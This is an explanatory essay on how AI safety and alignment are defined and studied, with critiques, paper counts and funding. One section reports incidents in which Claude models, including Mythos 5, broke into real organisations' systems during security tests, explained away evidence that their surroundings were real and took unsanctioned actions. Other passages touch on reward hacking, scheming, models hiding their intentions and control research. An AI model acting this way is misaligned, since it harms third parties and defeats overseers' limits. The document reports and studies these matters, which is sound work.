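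Technical progress explains much of this history. Researchers redefined scalable oversight as models became more capable, and they would probably study reward hacking under some name even without the agenda, because it makes companies' products worse. The agenda is most likely to have made a difference where little research existed before it. Amodei and colleagues say there was little on side effects and reward hacking, but a large literature on safe exploration. Researchers now actively study both neglected topics. The agenda may have steered them there, or coding agents may have made the problems hard to ignore.

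### Whose intentions define an accident

If an accident is a departure from what the designer intended, then what qualifies as an accident depends on whose intentions count. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argue in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* that mathematics cannot settle what "safe" means when the people a system affects want different things from it.

In the 2019 version of their paper, Dobbe and colleagues illustrate this with Rekognition, Amazon's face-recognition service. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used it to compare members of Congress with a database of arrest photos. The ACLU reported false matches, 40% of them for people of colour, and concluded that the service was unsafe for uses such as policing. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold lower than the company recommended for such a task. On Amazon's account, the product worked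 as designed and the ACLU misused it. A more accurate product might reduce the false matches, but people would still have to decide whether safety should depend on Amazon's instructions or on what happens to the people in the photographs.

Dobbe and colleagues think that developers make such choices throughout a project, often without noticing. Developers decide what information a model will ignore, which tests count as success, and whether people can object or withdraw. In the office, a robot that preserves everyone's belongings may also film the staff all day, which they might mind more than a broken vase. Dobbe and colleagues propose giving people affected by a system ways to dissent during its development, and keeping open the option of not building it.

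"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" partly recognized this. It says that there is no need to avoid a side effect everybody likes, and that the real aim is to protect other people's interests. But it suggests having the machine learn those interests, whereas Dobbe and colleagues want people to argue about them.

Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compare three of the five problems with real failures. Their example for safe exploration is the Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. The software failed to identify her, and the operator who should have intervened was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review recordings of operators but rarely did, and federal investigators faulted the company's "inadequate safety culture". Either better algorithms or regular review of the recordings might have prevented the death.

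Raji and Dobbe's example of a side effect is a privacy lawsuit over a contest Netflix ran to improve its film recommendations. They argue that a company may knowingly accept harm to others when it benefits, so researchers should not assume that designers mean well. Raji and Dobbe chose a few cases that suited their argument, so these cases can't establish how often management is to blame, but they do show that a purely technical list can miss a cause that accident investigators consider important.

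Two later papers extend the criticism. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) objects to calling harm "unintended" when a developer could have foreseen it, and argues that safety is a property of the whole system of people and machines. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) recommends senior safety posts and rewards for employees who are habitually critical, neither of which requires a new algorithm.

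The main reply is that researchers have to state a problem narrowly before they can solve it. Amodei defended his agenda in roughly this way, adding that research depends on specialisation, so some people can work on fairness while others work on unintended behaviour. In *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021), Andrus, Dean and colleagues accept that careful abstraction matters for technical work, but worry that researchers gain authority over public problems by presenting them as technically solvable.

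The reply is a persuasive defence of individual papers. Amodei and colleagues described reward hacking precisely, so researchers ten years later can measure it in a toy circuit or a software project, though they still cannot reliably prevent it. The reply is less persuasive as a defence of definitions like CSET's, because specialisation works only if somebody else takes up the remaining problems. A funder or government that equates AI safety with technical research may see no need to pay for a study of Uber's managers.

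## The several problems called "alignment"

People who accept a technical definition of AI safety often call their work alignment, but they don't all mean the same problem. In February 2024, Peli Grietzer and Tushita Jha listed six problems with this name in their essay "The problem with the word 'alignment'". They wrote it for the AI Objectives Institute, a research organisation interested in how markets and other institutions shape AI. The table pairs each problem with a line of research that it favours.

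| What people call "the alignment problem" | Research it favours |
|---|---|
| Preventing AI agents from taking over | Tests for models that hide what they are pursuing |
| Making an AI system's reasoning intelligible to people | Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model |
| Making AI good at the tasks its users or designers specify | Training on people's ratings of a model's answers |
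| Making AI strengthen people's control over their own lives | Design of the ways in which people and AI systems work together |
| Teaching advanced AI agents what humans value | Methods for inferring people's goals from their behaviour |
| Securing good long-term outcomes for society | Reform of the companies and governments that build and use AI |

Solving one of these problems can leave the others unsolved. Halting AI development would prevent a takeover, and a benevolent machine that kept everybody happy and made all their decisions might too, but neither would give people more control over their lives. An assistant that does exactly what it is told will also help people commit fraud if they tell it to.

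Grietzer and Jha argue that anyone who speaks of "the" alignment problem has assumed that one of the six problems is central and that the rest depend on it. For example, many mainstream AI researchers count any progress in getting models to do their tasks reliably as alignment work, while researchers who fear a takeover see it as product development relabeled as alignment. Grietzer and Jha want both sides to explain how they expect more reliable models to affect the risk of takeover.

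### The Berkeley model and the assistance game

The essay mainly criticises a view it calls the Berkeley model, after research in the late 2010s at CHAI, a centre at the University of California, Berkeley. On this view, an advanced AI agent either has human values or will try to take over. Teaching machines human values would therefore be practically necessary to prevent a takeover and practically enough to secure a good future. Grietzer and Jha accept that the view rests on well-developed arguments about why capable agents might seek power. They thought it had become somewhat less influential in technical research by 2024 but still influenced strategic thinking.

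Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had given value learning a mathematical form in 2016, which researchers now call an assistance game. A human and a machine receive the same reward, which depends on what the human wants, written θ. The human knows θ. The machine starts with only a probability for each possibility, P(θ), and revises it after seeing the human do something, written h:

P(θ | h) = P(h | θ) × P(θ) / P(h)

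Here P(h | θ) is the probability that a person who wants θ does h. The machine then takes the action with the highest expected reward.

Suppose an office robot finds a pile of papers and estimates that the owner is equally likely to want them thrown out or kept. The robot gains 10 points for throwing out unwanted papers and loses 20 for throwing out wanted ones. It loses 3 points for interrupting the owner to ask, but then does what the owner wants.

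| Action | Reward if the owner wants them gone | Reward if the owner wants to keep them | Expected reward at 50% "gone" | Expected reward at 90% "gone" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw them out | 10 | −20 | −5 | 7 |
| Leave them | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask first | 7 | −3 | 2 | 6 |

If there is a 50% chance that the owner wants the papers gone, the robot should ask. Now the owner drops the top sheet in the bin. The robot assumes that 90% of people who want the pile gone would do this, as would 10% of people who want to keep it. The probability that the owner wants the papers gone rises to 90%, so the robot should throw out the rest.

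This approach is appealing because a machine unsure of its goal has a reason to consult people, but it depends on correct assumptions about how people behave. Suppose the owner had spilled coffee on the top sheet, and 60% of people who wanted to keep the pile would still have thrown out a wet page. The probability that the owner wants the pile gone would then rise only to 60%, and the robot should still ask. If it doesn't know about the coffee, it will destroy papers the owner needs. Großmann (2026) argues more generally in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that behaviour is incomplete evidence of what people intend or value.

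The game also models only one source of misalignment. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) uses the economics of delegation to identify two: the machine may have the wrong objective, or the human and the machine may know different things. The office robot has the right objective by assumption and lacks only information.

### Objections to the Berkeley model

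Grietzer and Jha first object that the Berkeley model separates the technical question of how to give a machine values from the political question of which values to give it. They think one training method may suit some values better than others, so choosing a method may also narrow the choice of values. The assistance game with one human, for instance, leaves out a colleague who also needs the papers.

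They also say that learning human values is not clearly necessary or sufficient. People can be considerate friends without knowing everything their friends care about, and a machine could understand what people value without caring about it. The reader who had welcomed the first objection suspected that Grietzer and Jha had misunderstood the Berkeley model on this point, but did not explain how.

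The suspicion has some basis, at least for assistance games. The robot that knows nothing about the owner's wishes asks about them, much as a considerate friend would. The point about caring is stronger, because the game gives the human and the machine the same reward by definition. It therefore does not explain how to build a machine that pursues that reward. Someone worried about takeover would call this the main difficulty.

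The third objection is that the Berkeley model ignores the social and economic setting. Peter Eckersley, who founded the AI Objectives Institute, feared that markets would favour powerful systems that pursue profit at the public's expense. One commenter partly agreed, expecting companies to build AI that follows its creators' instructions, because doing so is profitable and much easier than teaching it human values. Society would then face the further problem of preventing disastrous conflict between people whose machines obey them.

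Other comments were about the word itself. One reader compared "alignment" to "ethics", a broad label that still tells you something about a person's work. Another proposed calling the prevention of takeover "AInotkilleveryoneism". Somebody objected that journalists would then take the field less seriously, so even specialists were judging names partly by how outsiders would react.

### Intent alignment

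Paul Christiano, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, had already proposed a narrower meaning in 2018, which he called intent alignment. In this sense, an AI system is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants.

A robot that destroys papers because it misunderstood what its owner wanted is still aligned in Christiano's sense. Making it better at understanding people is a separate task, as are deciding whose wishes it should serve and what to do when those wishes are harmful. This narrower definition gives researchers a more manageable problem, but they have to find out what a system is trying to do, which is harder to observe than what it does.

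The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) instead defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including whether it respects the limits it has been given. The robot that misread its owner would be misaligned by this definition. Christiano's definition gives an organisation more reason to study a model's motives, while AISI's also covers ordinary mistakes.

Neither kind of alignment guarantees safety in the engineering sense. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) classifies alignment as a system requirement, a statement of what the system should do to satisfy somebody's needs. A system can meet its requirements and still hurt people, because its owner may want something harmful. The paper argues that developers have used the confusion between alignment and safety to avoid proper risk assessment.

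### An argument that changes its meaning halfway

The ambiguity can also lead to bad arguments. Consider this one:

1. Training on human ratings improves alignment.
2. Alignment prevents an AI takeover.
3. Therefore, training on human ratings helps prevent an AI takeover.

"Alignment" means something different in each premise. In the first, it means following instructions and giving answers that users want. OpenAI used it in roughly this way in a 2022 paper on training models with human feedback, in which it described models that gave untruthful, toxic or unhelpful answers as not aligned with their users. In the second premise, it means not pursuing goals that conflict with ours. Each premise is plausible in its own sense, but together they don't support the conclusion.

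If we keep the first sense throughout, the second premise is that systems which follow instructions will not take over. Good behaviour on ordinary tests is not enough evidence for this, because a system that planned a takeover would also have reason to follow instructions until it was strong enough to succeed.

Better evidence would come from training two copies of a model, only one of them on human ratings, and putting both in situations where they would gain by disobeying and nobody seemed to be watching. If the copy trained on ratings disobeyed less often, that would support the argument, at least for similar models. Researchers would still need a reason to expect the same result from a much more capable system.

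Jha returned to these ambiguities in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026). The paper discusses three ideals (doing tasks reliably, avoiding harm to society, and avoiding takeover) and argues that the same intervention can serve one and damage another. For example, a model that makes fewer factual errors spreads less misinformation, but if it had hostile aims, its greater competence could make it better at deceiving its overseers. Training a model to keep objectionable statements out of its written reasoning may please users but teach it to hide its intentions.

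Jha and colleagues accept that some measures serve more than one ideal. Filtering the training data, for example, may help to avoid both takeover and harm to society, with little loss in how well a model does its tasks. They do not measure how often the ideals conflict, but they propose experiments to find out. They worry that an official who fears a model might copy itself to other computers could order an "alignment audit" and receive a test for demographic bias. An organisation can avoid that mistake fairly easily by naming the property it wants tested.

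### What "sociotechnical alignment" means

Some researchers use the term "sociotechnical alignment" to make clear that they are interested in society as well as models, but the term has no agreed meaning. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, reviewed 281 papers from 2022 to 2025 in the main archive of computational linguistics. Annotators read each title and abstract and recorded the desired behaviour of the AI system, and the label they used most often was "underspecified".

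Dönmez and Falenska then sorted the papers by how they framed alignment. The largest group, 75 papers, was about making models produce answers that people prefer. Another 66 dealt with values, morality or culture, 45 with bias and fairness, and 32 with safety constraints such as refusing harmful requests. The rest covered adapting models to individual users (25), working across languages (21), and staying accurate and consistent in conversation (17).

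Some of the underspecified papers may define their target after the abstract, and the review covers only one research community. But the closer reading also found papers in which "values" meant almost anything that could be measured or optimised. Dönmez and Falenska advise researchers to state what they are aligning, to what, and for whom.

The review also suggests a cause other than framing. The availability of data in which people compare a model's responses shaped the papers on preferred answers, which used those preferences as their standard of good behaviour. These researchers may have had the data before they defined alignment.

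Other authors use "sociotechnical alignment" for a much larger project. *Pluralism in AI Governance* (Wa Nkongolo, 2026) uses it to mean aligning whole systems of people, institutions and machines with collective welfare, mainly through regulation. It contrasts this with technical alignment, in which a system faithfully carries out its operator's intentions. A funder of "sociotechnical alignment" could therefore get either a less biased chatbot or a proposal for compulsory impact assessments.

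*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) finds the same lack of agreement about "value alignment". It criticises the field's narrow focus on the internal parts of a model, and repeats an argument by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres that this focus helps developers evade accountability. The framing may have that effect, but this doesn't show that researchers chose it for that purpose.

### Misaligned models and a misconfigured test

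In 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether a set of accidents was an alignment failure. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, reported that its Claude models had broken into three organisations' computer systems during security tests. The models had been asked to attack fictional targets and told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access.

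Anthropic initially judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models, acting on a false belief, had been doing what the test required. On Christiano's definition, the models would be well-intentioned but mistaken.

On 9 September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic withdrew that judgement and reported a fourth incident. It still considered the misconfiguration the immediate cause, but it now also found two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model explained away evidence that its surroundings were real, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

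The company was most worried about the model Claude Mythos 5. Researchers reran parts of its test with clearer signs that the systems were real, and the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

Each description leads to different remedies, which Anthropic set out in its reports from July to September.

| Description | What has to change | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| The test was misconfigured | The test environment and the checks on contractors who build it | Cut off internet access by default and verify this before each test; state which systems are off limits; watch tests as they run and stop any that go wrong |
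| The models were misaligned | How the company trains models and examines them before release | Remove training tasks that reward cheating; add impossible tasks that reward a model for stopping; test for biased reasoning |

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gave both descriptions on 31 August and pointed out that containment does not address why a model acted as it did. AISI makes the complementary point that a test environment must prevent harm even if the model misbehaves. The two sets of remedies are compatible, and a company that adopted only one would remain exposed to the failure the other addresses.

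The evidence that the new description led to the new remedies is weak. Anthropic changed its description because of an investigation in which it also learned what to fix. The company had begun repairing its training tasks before the July report, and in that report it already promised more training on the behaviour of Mythos 5. The wider description seems mainly to have added to work already under way.

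AISI's own tests of Mythos 5 help separate the two explanations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. An accidental internet connection cannot explain these actions, because AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation and found that the model often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

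But the misalignment in these incidents was not an attempted takeover. Anthropic found no sign that its models pursued any goal beyond the exercises testers set them or tried to evade oversight. Arguing that the models were trying to take over, because they were misaligned and misaligned AI tries to take over, would be the earlier equivocation in reverse.

In Anthropic's four incidents, the models ignored limits that the testers had in mind but had not written down. No prompt specified which systems were off limits. Großmann warns that if nobody defines the intention in advance, almost any harm can later count as "unintended". Blaming the model is fairer in the case of Mythos 5, because early in its run it had written that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet.

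The September report also provides material for a third description, based on how Anthropic chose what to release. The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One practised on tasks designed to teach it to respect boundaries. The other did not, and its training also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found this second version much more usable, and Anthropic chose it even though it did slightly worse on alignment tests, by a margin within the usual variation between training runs.

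Anthropic now says it was a mistake to leave out the boundary tasks. In a later experiment, a version trained on more of them averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, while the released model averaged 4.1. The company says it will not accept such a compromise in more powerful models. But if the problem is how a developer weighs usability against alignment, another remedy would be to let someone outside the product team block a release.

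## What AI safety and AI ethics researchers studied, 2020 to 2025

If definitions of AI safety steer research, the effect should show up in what researchers publish. Harding and Kirk-Giannini thought people in the field define AI safety broadly but work on a narrow part of it. Several teams have counted papers on AI safety and AI ethics. They agree that the two fields mostly study different things, but disagree about how large each field is and how much safety research concerns catastrophes.

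### The growth of safety research

Silva and Oduro (2026) give the most detailed count in *Whose Safety?* They collected 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025: four on machine learning, three on computational linguistics and three on AI ethics. They used a language model to classify each paper by its main concern, based on its title and abstract. "Ethics" meant harm that AI systems do to people and groups, such as discrimination or loss of privacy. "Safety" meant aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. A second pass removed papers in which the concern was only a minor topic, leaving 4,226 on ethics and 2,182 on safety.

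The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of the total, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. It more than tripled between 2023 and 2024, from 160 to 580. Ethics papers made up between 5% and 7% of the total every year and numbered 1,213 in 2025.

Safety papers therefore outnumbered ethics papers by only 69 in 2025, a small lead given how hard the papers are to classify. Silva and Oduro had a different language model repeat the second pass on a sample. The two models agreed 85% of the time on whether a paper's concern was central enough to count, but much of that agreement would be expected by chance. The lead is more secure at the machine-learning and linguistics conferences, where Silva and Oduro counted 1,255 safety papers and 836 ethics papers.

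Interpretability, alignment training and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) accounted for 72% of the safety papers. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about biological risk, tests for dangerous capabilities, models that scheme against their overseers, or "control", which means limiting the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned.

Silva and Oduro conclude that the catastrophes cited in public to justify the field are almost absent from its peer-reviewed work. This is true of the conferences they studied, but they left out preprints, workshops, company reports and the conferences' separate benchmark tracks, where much of this research appears. A researcher may also study interpretability because she fears a catastrophe but not say so in the abstract.

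The share of safety papers about understanding models fell from 56% in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while the share about attacking models, defending them, restricting them or testing them for threats rose from 18% to 60%. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how rational agents behave, fell from 18% to less than 1%. The number of agent foundations papers rose slightly, from six to about eight, but the rest of the field grew much faster. The 2020 percentages are based on only 34 papers.

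### Evidence about models and evidence about people

Safety researchers rely heavily on automated metrics, which are scores a computer can calculate, such as the percentage of harmful requests a model refuses. Ethics researchers also use them often, but are much more likely than safety researchers to study people or systems in use. A paper can appear in several rows of this table.

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
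|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internal workings | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on a model | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Evidence from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

About 11% of safety abstracts have at least one sentence that mentions harm AI causes to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. Part of this gap exists because Silva and Oduro define ethics research as research on harm to people, and they did not count safety abstracts that mentioned only catastrophic risk or "harmful content". Within safety, the rate varies from 2% of interpretability papers to 22% of red-teaming papers and 46% of auditing papers.

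Thirty-seven percent of safety abstracts describe no harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition requires a project to aim at reducing harm, but a reader of these abstracts would have to infer that aim.

Silva and Oduro were mainly interested in racism against Black people. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names a Black community. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that the classification rules put most research on social bias under ethics, so they also checked which vocabulary authors used. Of 254 papers that focus on race, three describe racial harm in terms of safety.

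Some of the other papers found that measures meant to make models safer, such as toxic-language filters, harm speakers of African American English. The researchers presented this as an ethical problem, though a faulty safety filter could easily count as a safety problem. This is fairly good evidence that the labels affect how people describe their work, but weaker evidence that they affect what people choose to study, since the researchers may have used words they expected reviewers to like.

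### Why the counts disagree

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) found that the two fields were almost the same size. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, kept those that matched at least one of 216 keywords, and had a language model discard the irrelevant ones. Of the 6,442 papers left, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords, and 609 matched both.

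The two studies differ mainly in what they mean by safety. Roytburg and Miller include robustness, which is a system's ability to cope with noisy or unfamiliar data, and explanations of how a model reached its answer. Silva and Oduro put most such work on ordinary models in a separate class called reliability. Among papers in both datasets, Silva and Oduro agreed with 81% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics labels but only 27% of their safety labels. They classed another 31% of those safety-labeled papers as reliability and 32% as general machine learning.

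The choice of conferences also matters. Roytburg and Miller could not include the 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences. Silva and Oduro found that safety overtook ethics in 2025, and 43% of the papers they studied from that year came from these two conferences.

Other search terms produce different results. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two databases for AI papers containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align", read them, and selected 383. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, for example image classifiers that fail on corrupted pictures. Only some papers in the smallest group, on undesirable behaviour, mentioned existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues a long tradition of engineering and is much broader than existential risk.

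Their search would probably have produced this result even if many people were working on existential risk. The search term "robust" returns many papers on noisy data, and they excluded the online forums where people who worry about existential risk often write. The search also ended in November 2023, before most of the growth that Silva and Oduro recorded.

*Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) counted safety papers using keywords that covered hate speech and factual errors as well as weapons and cyberattacks. By that count, the share of safety papers at leading AI conferences rose from about 9% in 2022 to about 12% in 2025. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) also treated ethics and bias as part of safety, but covered only generative AI (systems that produce text or images) at eleven companies and universities.

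Suppose researchers at those eleven institutions write three papers. The table gives the most likely classification of each.

| Imaginary paper | Silva and Oduro | Roytburg and Miller | Strauss and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A conference paper on helping an image classifier cope with blurred photos | Reliability | Safety | Not counted, because the classifier is not generative |
| A conference paper on a chatbot that stereotypes speakers of African American English | Ethics | Ethics | Safety, in the category "ethics and bias" |
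| A company's research post on whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon | Not counted | Not counted | Safety |

People can cite research to show that safety has overtaken ethics, equals it or includes it, depending on how they define safety. The finding that safety research grew quickly under the narrow definition is fairly secure, because Silva and Oduro applied the same rules to every year. But it doesn't show how much research addresses making AI safe in the broader sense that Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer.

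### How separate the two fields are

*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces AI safety and AI ethics to somewhat different origins. Both fields took shape from the mid-2010s, but safety researchers concentrated at first on alignment, while ethics grew out of older research on the social effects of algorithms and gained momentum when deployed systems began to do visible harm.

Roytburg and Miller measured the separation by co-authorship and found that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field. Random pairing between two groups of similar size would give about 50%.

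The 83.1% figure overstates how specialised the authors are. Of the 4,564 people with at least two papers in the dataset, 51% had matched keywords from both fields. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaborations between authors who work exclusively on one side. But two such authors from opposite sides could not have written a paper together, because that paper would put at least one of them in the mixed group. The calculation must therefore have assigned some mixed authors to a side.

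Roytburg and Miller also warn that the connection between the two fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors appear in 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors that link a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was still 53%, so most of this concentration probably reflects how scientists collaborate in general.

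Only 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher were connected within five steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels were assigned at random. The share was even lower for pairs of ethics researchers, at 15.0%, so ethics researchers are about as far from each other as they are from safety researchers.

Counting co-authorships also misses people who read and use the other field's work without meeting its authors. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) instead compares the content of 3,550 papers. One of the two researchers read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three risks and up to three remedies.

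Ethics papers most often dealt with discrimination, exclusion and toxic language, and proposed fairer or more inclusive design. Safety papers most often dealt with badly specified or badly evaluated systems, and proposed ways to make them robust. Only ethics researchers paid much attention to software that manages workers, or to people who cannot challenge an automated decision. Few researchers outside safety studied agents that improve themselves, or models whose written reasoning does not reflect how they reached their answers.

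The fields also share problems, including unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, malicious use and models that nobody can interpret, but their researchers often have different reasons for wanting to solve them. If a bank's model rejects a loan application, an ethics researcher might want an explanation so that the applicant can contest the decision, while a safety researcher might want one so that engineers can find any fault before the model makes more decisions.

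Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers, but these counts don't measure the relative size of the two fields because the two sets were collected differently. For ethics, they took all the papers from two conferences, FAccT and AIES. No conference is devoted only to AI safety, so they took safety papers from the earlier review, 35 laboratories and various individuals.

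This collection probably exaggerates the contrast between ethics and safety research, because it leaves out the machine-learning and linguistics conferences where Silva and Oduro found that two-thirds of ethics papers appear. Almost half of the ethics papers at NeurIPS and ICML concern privacy, whereas FAccT and AIES publish more on governance, participation and accountability. Some of the difference between "ethics" and "safety" therefore reflects which conferences the papers come from.

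Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that the language of the two fields is becoming more similar, mainly because safety abstracts increasingly resemble ethics abstracts. This may be because the fields are converging, or because researchers in both are using the same AI tools to write.

Both fields have arguments for staying apart. Roytburg and Miller describe a "distraction argument", that work on unlikely catastrophes takes talent and money away from helping people whom AI already harms. They contrast this with a "scoping argument", that calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague for an engineer to act on. The distraction argument assumes that the fields compete for the same resources. It would be weaker if catastrophic risk attracted money that would never have gone to research on discrimination, but counting papers can't show whether that happened.

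### Companies and universities

Strauss and colleagues asked whether researchers study AI systems in real-world use. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used a language model to identify 1,178 of these as research on safety and reliability.

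Companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing, most of which happens before a model's release. Research on ethics and bias came mostly from universities. The companies also had more influence than one would expect from their number of papers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the six universities.

The researchers then searched all the generative-AI papers for words linked to high-risk uses and problems, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched. They counted eight company papers and 53 university papers on misinformation, after dividing the credit for joint papers. None of the papers on how AI influences behaviour dealt with addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots.

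Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a philosophy of existential risk that treats the model itself as the danger. A company has little reason to publish evidence that its product misleads patients. But universities don't sell chatbots, and their figure was only two percentage points higher. Another explanation in the study is that companies keep the records of how people use their products. A university researcher would need months of real conversations to study addiction, but can test an unreleased feature of alignment on any model whose weights are public.

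The company figure may also understate what companies know, because this count would miss any research on users that a company keeps private. Strauss and colleagues cite reports that Google DeepMind was publishing less for competitive reasons.

### What philanthropists asked for

Funders have to describe the research they want before anyone does it, so their calls for proposals are a good place to look for how framing steers research. In 2025, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered about $40 million over five months, and possibly much more if the applications were good enough. Its stated purpose was to improve "our understanding and control of AI". Grants could pay for anything from access to a company's models to the launch of a new research organisation.

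According to Granted AI, a directory of grants, the funding call aimed to reduce catastrophic risks and covered 21 research areas, including adversarial machine learning, model transparency and the psychology of language models. If we infer the problem from the proposed research, as Bacchi would, the problem is that people do not understand AI models well enough to control them.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, uses similar language in its later calls. Its call on AI governance, according to the listing *Request for Proposals*, sought projects to "help mitigate catastrophic risks from advanced AI". Through *Project Tailwind* (2026), Coefficient Giving is looking for founders of ambitious safety initiatives because "the world is not ready for transformative AI". This frames the problem as a shortage of organisations as well as knowledge.

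Other funders also focus on the most capable models. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, invited proposals in 2026 on understanding, predicting and controlling risks from frontier AI. *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* lists two grant sizes, up to $1 million and from $1 million to more than $5 million.

Coefficient Giving also funds work on AI's social effects, but separately from its safety research. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a $10–30 million call on health and wellbeing, with particular attention to people in low- and middle-income countries. A study of whether diagnostic software misjudges patients in Kenya would fit this call much better than the one for technical safety research. The foundation therefore defines safety narrowly but still funds some of the work that the definition excludes. The sums are hard to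 compare because each comes from a single call and the calls were a year apart.

The topics in the 2025 call resemble what safety researchers were already publishing. Model transparency corresponds roughly to interpretability, and adversarial machine learning to red-teaming and robustness against attack. These research areas make up about 60% of Silva and Oduro's safety papers. Open Philanthropy could have influenced what researchers studied or been influenced by it, because it chose its topics with the help of technical advisers, who presumably knew what the field was doing.

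The number of safety papers jumped in 2024, before this call opened, so the call did not start the growth. A grant made in mid-2025 would seldom lead to a conference paper that year. But Open Philanthropy had been funding AI safety for years, so its earlier grants may have helped.

Philanthropy may have had more effect on work that these counts miss. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that Coefficient Giving supports, runs on a $36 million grant. Redwood is best known for research on AI control. Silva and Oduro found only two papers mainly about control in six years of conferences, so an organisation can work on a topic that their data barely includes.

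### Chatbots and cheap benchmarks

The strongest alternative to framing as an explanation for what researchers studied is that they followed the technology. Chalkidis and Søgaard found that the share of papers at leading conferences that were about generative AI rose from about 15% in 2022 to about half in 2025. The changes within safety research fit this explanation well. Work on red-teaming, safeguards and alignment training grew as companies released chat models, while agent foundations, which doesn't require chat models, stayed about as small as before.

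Ethics researchers had access to the same chatbots, yet their share of papers hardly changed. This seems to count against the explanation, but the share may have stayed flat because of how papers were classified. Silva and Oduro treat an attack on an image classifier as reliability research and the same kind of attack on a language model as safety research. Someone who switched from classifiers to chatbots in 2023 would therefore have been counted as a safety researcher without changing her mind about the dangers of AI, while an ethics researcher who switched from hiring software to chatbots would still have been counted under ethics. Papers on race and generative models rose from one in 2020 to about 37 in 2025, which is some evidence that ethics researchers did switch.

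Convenience probably explains much of the choice of methods. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that researchers prefer harms that are easy to identify and likely to lead to a publication. A computer can detect a slur in a single reply, but emotional dependence develops over many conversations. In 2025, they found ten papers on threats to thinking or mental health among about 18,000. They also mention regulation, companies' commercial interests and the industry's influence over universities, but say their list of causes rests heavily on their own perception.

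Convenience is less useful for explaining which easy topics researchers choose. A benchmark for stereotypes can be about as easy to score as one for weapon-making instructions, so researchers who only wanted a quick paper could work on either. Definitions, grants and the kinds of papers particular conferences favor could have more influence on that choice.

Money and technical progress are also hard to separate, because much of the money comes from AI. Stan reports that the next wave of safety funding depended on AI companies selling shares to the public. Chen (2026) reports in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that Anthropic has since done so, and suspects that major individual donors have much of their wealth tied up in AI. A successful new model can therefore give researchers something to study and donors more money to fund the research.

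None of these teams recorded who funded each paper, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list the influence of funding as an open question. Many papers name their funders, so someone could check whether grant recipients changed topics after receiving the money, and compare them with applicants the same foundation narrowly rejected.

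## The 2023 Bletchley summit and the government institutes that followed

Governments, like funders, have to decide which harms from AI deserve their attention. The UK made its choice public in 2023 by hosting the first international summit on AI safety. About 150 officials, executives, academics and campaigners met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November.

### A summit about two risks

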